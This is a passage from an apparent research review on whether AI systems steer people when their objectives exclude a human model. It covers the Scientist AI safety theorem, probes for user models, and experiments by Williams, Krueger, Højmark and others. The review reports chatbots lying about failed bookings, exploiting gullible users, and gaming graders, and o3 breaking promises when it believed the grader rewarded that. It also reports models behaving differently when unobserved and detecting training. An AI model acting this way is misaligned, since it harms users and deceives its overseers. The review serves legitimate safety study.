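The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a *dangerous* predictor. Designers first specify a harmful event, such as severe mental harm to many users of a chatbot. A predictor is dangerous if, under the posterior, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than an agreed amount compared with never answering.

The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and uses two quantities:

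- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among the random networks with which training might start.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C times its initial value, and so at most C × R. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R.

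If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the limit is 1, so the theorem doesn't constrain the chance at all.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If C exists, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved |
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R is small | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| C is small | Argued |
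| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| A predictor that matched the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Nobody chose the prior or the data in order to steer people | Assumed |

The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before it reaches the exact posterior. If training did reach the exact posterior, the system's safety would depend on the posterior and the guardrail, and the theorem would be unnecessary.

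### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument that R is small relies on the premise that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, which can happen only if the predictor misjudges all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all of them.

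The number in the illustration is tiny almost entirely because it treats the mistakes as independent. A predictor that wrongly believed flattery to be harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If one predictor in a million at some level of loss had this belief and was dangerous because of it, R would be at least one in a million. The paper says that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption the illustration can't be used to estimate R.

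The design requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, so such a broad misconception should raise the loss, and training should correct it. But this works only if the posterior assigns a high probability to the harm. If the data wrongly suggest that flattery is harmless, the posterior will give harm a low probability, and the predictor won't count as dangerous however many people it hurts. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by poor data, which are a serious concern for human models.

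R is also very hard to measure. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands, but note that this could show only that R is large, not that it is small.

### Whether training favors them

The case for a small C is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. If it concentrates on them, it must do so by accident. An appendix makes this more precise for a single band:

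dangerous share ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

d is roughly the number of independent ways predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous ones become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. K₀ measures how biased the random starting networks are towards dangerous predictors, and K measures how well the information available to training, such as the slope of the loss, happens to identify them. The authors expect dΨ to be by far the largest term, because d is enormous and K should depend only on how many errors the harm requires.

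That expectation could fail. Training selects an extremely unusual set of networks, the ones that predict well, without any signal about consequences. Some kinds of internal planning that improve predictions might also make networks better at steering people, and training would then favor those networks for their accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the dΨ term could also be small if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. It proposes checking whether information available to training can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors within a band. This would be a useful test of C, though its results would depend on how closely the stand-ins resembled actual dangerous predictors.

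### Knowledge the predictor cannot express

A predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer offers some protection, because it has to state the ideas behind an answer in ordinary language. The predictor then assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities help determine the answer. A plausible explanation that doesn't support the answer should make the probabilities inconsistent, which raises the loss.

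This can't expose knowledge that the network never expresses in words. Bengio and colleagues say the problem is only partly solved. They rely on the theorem for the rest, arguing that hidden knowledge causes serious harm only if it produces many coordinated errors. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which should make coordination harder, although a fixed tendency in the network could produce coordinated errors without memory.

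One experiment gives some reason for concern. LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods disturb networks in a similar way, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use these disturbances to recognize that it is in training. If a predictor could do this, it might answer honestly in training and differently afterward. The experiment used existing language models, not the Scientist AI's predictor, and it didn't show any model behaving this way.

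Most of the evidence for the Scientist AI is still theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument, says the team proposes experiments to test the argument's assumptions. Later that month, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

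### Successive versions

A training run that follows the rule doesn't reward a predictor for manipulating the data that later versions will learn from. But developers will train many versions and see how people respond to each. The rule allows them to record those responses in a new dataset and train a new predictor to explain them, but not to keep a version because its published forecasts did well.

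It can be hard to avoid selecting a predictor for its consequences. Suppose developers notice that users trust one version more, and adjust the prior or data selection to make the next version resemble it. No single run contains a reward for consequences, but the developers have chosen a predictor for its effects on people. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a neutral prior and dataset. A company selling forecasts would have an obvious reason to make such adjustments.

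### Agents built on top

An honest predictor can also be part of a system that manipulates people. Suppose the news app's developers write a scaffold that uses the predictor to estimate how many clicks each two-day plan would get. The estimates are correct, and the scaffold picks the plan with the most clicks, which is to show outrage on both days. This hooks the reader, even though the predictor has followed the training rule throughout.

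The developers could at least find out in advance that outrage hooks readers, because they could query the predictor too. But the guardrail would block the plan only if they had listed this as a harm, so they would still have to decide which kinds of influence are manipulative. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful events to designers, and say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem.

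Lu and Bengio describe a broader arrangement in which the scaffold proposes actions, such as installing a software update, and the predictor estimates their benefits and risks. Independent checks and human approval supplement the predictor. These additions matter because an agent that keeps proposing actions is also searching for the predictor's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one in 1,000 harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor or questions designed to fool it.

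Restricting what people can ask would prevent some of this misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might answer only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents would behave. A political campaign then couldn't use it to find the message most likely to change a voter's mind. But a news service also couldn't ask which stories a reader would find useful, so the public would lose much of the benefit of a system that models people.

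## Whether a capable optimizer rebuilds the excluded human model

A news app that gets no credit for hooking its readers may still learn a great deal about them, and may still act on what it learns. Discussions of these designs often run together three claims about a system:

1. It contains a human model.
2. It uses that model to choose actions for their effect on people.
3. Training or planning rewards it for doing so.

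Keeping the human model out of the objective is meant to make only claim 3 false. Claim 1 can stay true, and claim 2 stays true if systems steer people even when they get no credit for it.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. To test claim 1, researchers look inside the network for information about people. To test claim 2, they change the system's assumptions about people and see whether its actions change. Claim 3 depends on the whole training procedure, including how developers choose which versions to keep. A forecaster trained only on past events may satisfy only claim 1. A recommender at the start of ordinary training satisfies claim 3 but not yet claim 2, because training gives it an incentive to steer readers before it has learned how.

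### Traces of people in the data

After user profiles are deleted, a model can still infer some of the information in them from other data. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether language models could work out personal details from the advertisements people had seen online. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified education level 51 percent of the time and employment 53 percent, compared with about 34 and 38 percent for human judges. The ads were probably informative partly because advertisers' systems had chosen whom to show them to.

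Establishing what a model represents internally is harder. Researchers often use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using artificial conversations with different kinds of users. The probes were very accurate, which seemed to show that the model represents its user internally. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters, without a language model, did almost as well.

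| User attribute | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The probes may therefore have picked up the wording of the conversations rather than a conclusion the model had drawn about the user. This doesn't show that the model lacks a user model. To test whether it has one, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away.

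Results from conversations with real people are much weaker. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma using the Community Alignment dataset. In some later layers, the probes beat simple guessing for most attributes, but their scores mostly stayed below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So language models can infer a good deal about people from indirect evidence, but nobody has shown that they routinely keep an accurate demographic profile of whoever is talking to them. Steering a user may not require such a profile, since a system only has to predict how she will respond.

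### Learning which users to exploit

If influencing people raises the reward, training can build whatever human model is needed to do it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It held therapy-style conversations, booked tickets, gave advice about risky activities and answered political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. Each training round treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the updated chatbot then held new conversations.

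When harmful tactics could win over every user, the chatbot learned them within a few rounds. In the booking task, for example, the booking tool always failed without the user seeing it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy conversations. Users they call gameable gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a bad habit such as gambling, and the others did not. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

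Nobody separately trained the chatbot to predict which users were gameable, but it had a strong hint in this version of the experiment. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues removed the hint in follow-up experiments, where half the users were gameable.

| What the chatbot could see | Result |
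|---|---|
| No profile, but an opening message that made the user's type fairly clear | It learned the harmful behavior faster than with the original profiles |
| No profile, and an opening message that gave little away | It struggled to tell users apart in one exchange but had no trouble with two |
| Identical opening messages from both kinds of user | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users |
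| Profiles that differed only in the user's favorite color | It learned the harmful behavior faster than with the original profiles |

A person's favorite color has nothing to do with how easily they can be manipulated. It predicted the ratings only because the researchers had made red the favorite of gameable users and blue the favorite of the others. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" in the original version may even have slowed learning by making a safety-trained model more careful.

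A little arithmetic shows why the reward encourages this kind of inference. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by G and lowers any other user's rating by L. If a share p of users are gameable and the chatbot can't tell them apart, encouragement pays only when

pG > (1 − p)L.

With p at 2 percent, G would have to be more than 49 times L. A chatbot that can recognize gameable users gains by encouraging them, however small G is. When few users are gameable, nearly all the gain from exploiting them depends on identifying them.

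Myopic training would not have helped, because the main therapy experiment gave the chatbot a single reply per conversation. The defenses that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results:

- **Safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy conversations fell only a little. The chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks improved anyway.
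- **Screening.** GPT-4o mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder to spot.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, probably because the tests contained nothing that resembled a gameable user.

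The users were all simulated, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. Exploitation was rewarded throughout, so the experiment is good evidence that withholding a user model gives little protection if using one is still rewarded, but it doesn't test designs that withhold that reward. Williams and colleagues point out one advantage of paid annotators over users as judges. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

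### Selection outside the training loop

A process that runs around the main training can also give a learner credit for influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied *population-based training*, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. The method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth.

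In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. A myopic learner should defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always did. When the researchers added population-based training with a large population, many learners cooperated, although each still trained only on its immediate reward.

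This happens because a learner that always cooperates gets 0 at every step and one that always defects gets −½. The outer process compares their latest rewards and keeps the cooperators. Each learner's current reward already reflects what that learner did earlier, so the outer process doesn't have to look ahead. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made such failures more common.

Some myopic learners failed even without an outer process. A myopic form of Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it learns to associate cooperating with good rewards. Uesato and colleagues had to correct a similar flaw in their Q-learning version of decoupled approval.

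Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not. Making a learner myopic may only hide its incentive to influence the future, and changing the training procedure can reveal that incentive even if the reward stays the same.

Their remedy is *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner comes next in that copy. Suppose a share c of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and each learner is equally likely to follow any other.

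| Learner | Average reward without swapping | Average reward with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | c − 1 |
| Always defects | −½ | c − ½ |

With swapping, defectors stay half a point ahead for any value of c, so selection favors myopic behavior. In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its normal level in most cases. But with 10 learners and replacement at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

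Swapping did not work in the simulated news service that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, they found that population-based training increased the change in interests above 60 percent accuracy and reduced it below that. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a safety test on a weak system could miss the problem.

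### Choosing among versions of a product

Companies often run *A/B tests*, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users. A company that keeps the version with the most clicks acts much like the outer process in population-based training. It selects for effects on users that increase clicks, even if it trained every version myopically.

Suppose one version of the two-day news app always shows the balanced feed and another always shows outrage. The table gives clicks per reader under three ways of running the test.

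| Test | Balanced version | Outrage version | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version keeps its readers for both days | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Outrage |
| The versions swap readers overnight | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Outrage |
| Each version gets new readers every day | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Balanced |

Swapping fails here because a hooked reader helps the outrage version but hurts the balanced one. In the game, a cooperator adds one point to the next learner's reward whatever that learner does. A hooked reader gives an outrage feed 5 more clicks than a mixed reader would and a balanced feed 4 fewer, so the outrage version gains when its hooked readers are passed to the balanced version. Something similar may explain why swapping failed in the simulated news service.

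Using new readers every day gives the right answer but can miss real improvements that take time to appear. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that people may have stopped asking an old chatbot for things it did badly. If a new model does those things well, a live test will show the improvement only after users discover it and start asking again. A benchmark gives both models the same prompts, while a long A/B test compares them on the prompts users send after adapting to each model. To measure this kind of benefit, a company therefore has to let each version change its users' behavior for a while, but a version that hooks users will also score well on the same test.

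Selection by A/B test is probably weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because a company compares fewer versions and replaces them less often. But it can still matter, as when OpenAI preferred the GPT-4o candidate called HH partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

### Goals and habits from earlier training

A restricted objective may apply to only one stage of a system's training, and the system may bring aims from other stages, possibly including pleasing whoever or whatever is grading it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and some newer models. During reinforcement learning aimed at improving their capabilities, the models reasoned more and more about how their tasks were rewarded, graded or overseen. A sceptical reply, *Models may behave differently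 in graded episodes*, cites the post's own statements that successful reward hacking remained very rare and that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

A model can also reason about a grader without acting on its conclusions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3's actions depended on what it believed the grader wanted. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what it took, and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. It matters that the grader and leadership disagree, because a well-meaning model that reads only about the grader might assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

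Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

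The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the models' choices changed much less during training.

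This is evidence for claim 2 that probes alone can't provide. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that interfering with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

The o3 results are limited evidence. They come from one training run, without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader was an automated process, not a person. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards pleasing the grader, so the results are consistent with the view that steering requires credit. But decoupled and myopic approval also train a system to earn a judge's approval, so they could teach it the same habit of working out what the judge wants.

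It is uncertain whether an unwanted aim would survive later training under a restricted objective. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied the reverse case, in which developers teach a model good behavior and later training undermines it. They trained a small OpenAI model to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on similar tasks, but on dissimilar written tasks it still cheated less than a model that had never learned the rules. Khursheed and colleagues also cite some recent studies in which the effects of early training lasted and others in which they didn't. If unwanted aims persist in the same way as good behavior, they may last longest in situations that the later training doesn't cover.

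Later training can strengthen such a habit. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning amplified a model's tendency to behave differently when unobserved, although the reward never favored this. A control model without the same earlier training mostly showed no such effect.

### Manipulation tests on frontier models

A finished model may also manipulate people in some tasks and not in others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six kinds of task, including debating, selling and sorting email. It defined manipulation as influencing others by distorting, withholding or arranging information so as to undermine an informed decision.

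The models' rankings in one task barely predicted their rankings in another. For example, the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. Across the first five tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

Incentives mattered when they changed a model's payoff. In a bargaining task, two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to their reported valuations of the tokens. When the penalty for lying outweighed the gain, five of the six models almost stopped lying, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. In four other tasks, the prompt only restated or emphasized a goal the model already had, and this had little effect.

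In the email task, a hidden instruction told the model that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost none of these messages under any condition. Llama suppressed about a fifth of them even when told never to let the topic affect how it handled a message.

These results are evidence against a general drive to manipulate in current models. They also mean developers can't rule out claim 2 with a single test, because a model that behaves well in one task may not in the next. In most tasks, the targets were other AI systems or scripted customers, and Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether the models realized they were being tested.

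### Whether the separation would last

The argument that the separation holds starts with training, which has no systematic tendency to reinforce steering people if steering never raises the score. Steering also takes effort, because the system has to predict how people will change, make a plan and often give up something now, as the news app gives up a click on day 1 to hook its reader. If the objective ignores the later gain, the lost click only lowers the score, and training should discourage the plan. This is how retraining with MONA removed an existing hack from an agent that had learned to block the camera.

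The experiments mostly fit this argument. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, exploiting users increased the reward. Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners usually stayed myopic until a process outside their training began to favor cooperation. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues amplified a tendency that they had helped create.

The opposing argument is that training often doesn't penalize steering and that the system constantly uses the skill steering requires. If a mixed reader liked both feeds equally, myopic training would not favor either one, so an app that had learned elsewhere to show outrage would keep doing so. An assistant also has to predict how people will take its answers in order to explain things well, so training keeps improving its human model for legitimate reasons. If such a system acquired a long-term goal from another stage of training, it might work out how to steer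 people by reasoning, without having practiced it.

Path-specific objectives have this weakness too. They remove one motive for steering people, so they offer little protection if the system gets another.

More capable systems would also be better at exploiting small mistakes in the design. A weak recommender may never detect that hooking readers makes the company slightly more likely to keep that version, but a stronger one might. A general-purpose model also goes through many rounds of training and selection, and each round can reward it for its effects on people. Even the Scientist AI's safety bound doesn't cover developers adjusting the next version after seeing how users respond to the last.

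On present evidence, the separation looks fairly plausible for a narrow system that developers train from scratch under a single restricted objective, but much less plausible for a general-purpose language model that a company keeps retraining and comparing based on how users respond.

### An experiment that could decide

The experiments so far either rewarded steering or left the system's earlier aims uncontrolled. A better test would train capable language models under a restricted objective and then adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to find out whether they use what they know about people's weaknesses:

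1. Take language models of several sizes. Train one copy of each with MONA and another with ordinary reinforcement learning, and leave a third as it was. The trained copies answer questions for simulated users over several conversations. Flattery slightly lowers a user's current rating but makes some users rate later answers more generously. Only ordinary training gives credit for the later ratings.
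2. Make two versions of every copy with invented documents. In one version's documents, flattery makes people who like red more generous later and has no such effect on people who like blue. In the other's, the colors are reversed. Both sets say that everyone would rather not be flattered.
3. Measure how often each model flatters the users it has read are susceptible, and subtract how often it flatters the others.

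A model whose only goal was to serve its users would have no reason to treat the two groups differently. The size of any difference, and where it appears, would distinguish the main possibilities.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A gap only after ordinary training | The separation holds, at least for models of this size |
| A gap of similar size after MONA and without further training | The habit came from earlier training, and MONA did not remove it |
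| A gap after MONA that grows with more training or larger models | The separation erodes even though nothing rewards steering |

Researchers could then repeatedly keep the MONA-trained versions with the best later ratings, to see how much selection it takes to bring steering back.

Using colors would also reduce the number of conversations the experiment needs. Suppose one model flatters susceptible users in 1 percent of conversations and another does so in 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 conversations with susceptible users for each model. If only 2 percent of the population were susceptible and researchers had to find those users first, they would need about 115,000 conversations for each model.

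If no gap appeared, the documents might not have worked. Højmark and colleagues needed a lot of trial and error before models reliably acted on theirs. The ordinary copy should show a gap if the documents work, so it can be used to check for this. It would be harder to rule out that a very capable model had noticed the change to its beliefs and was hiding how it would normally behave.
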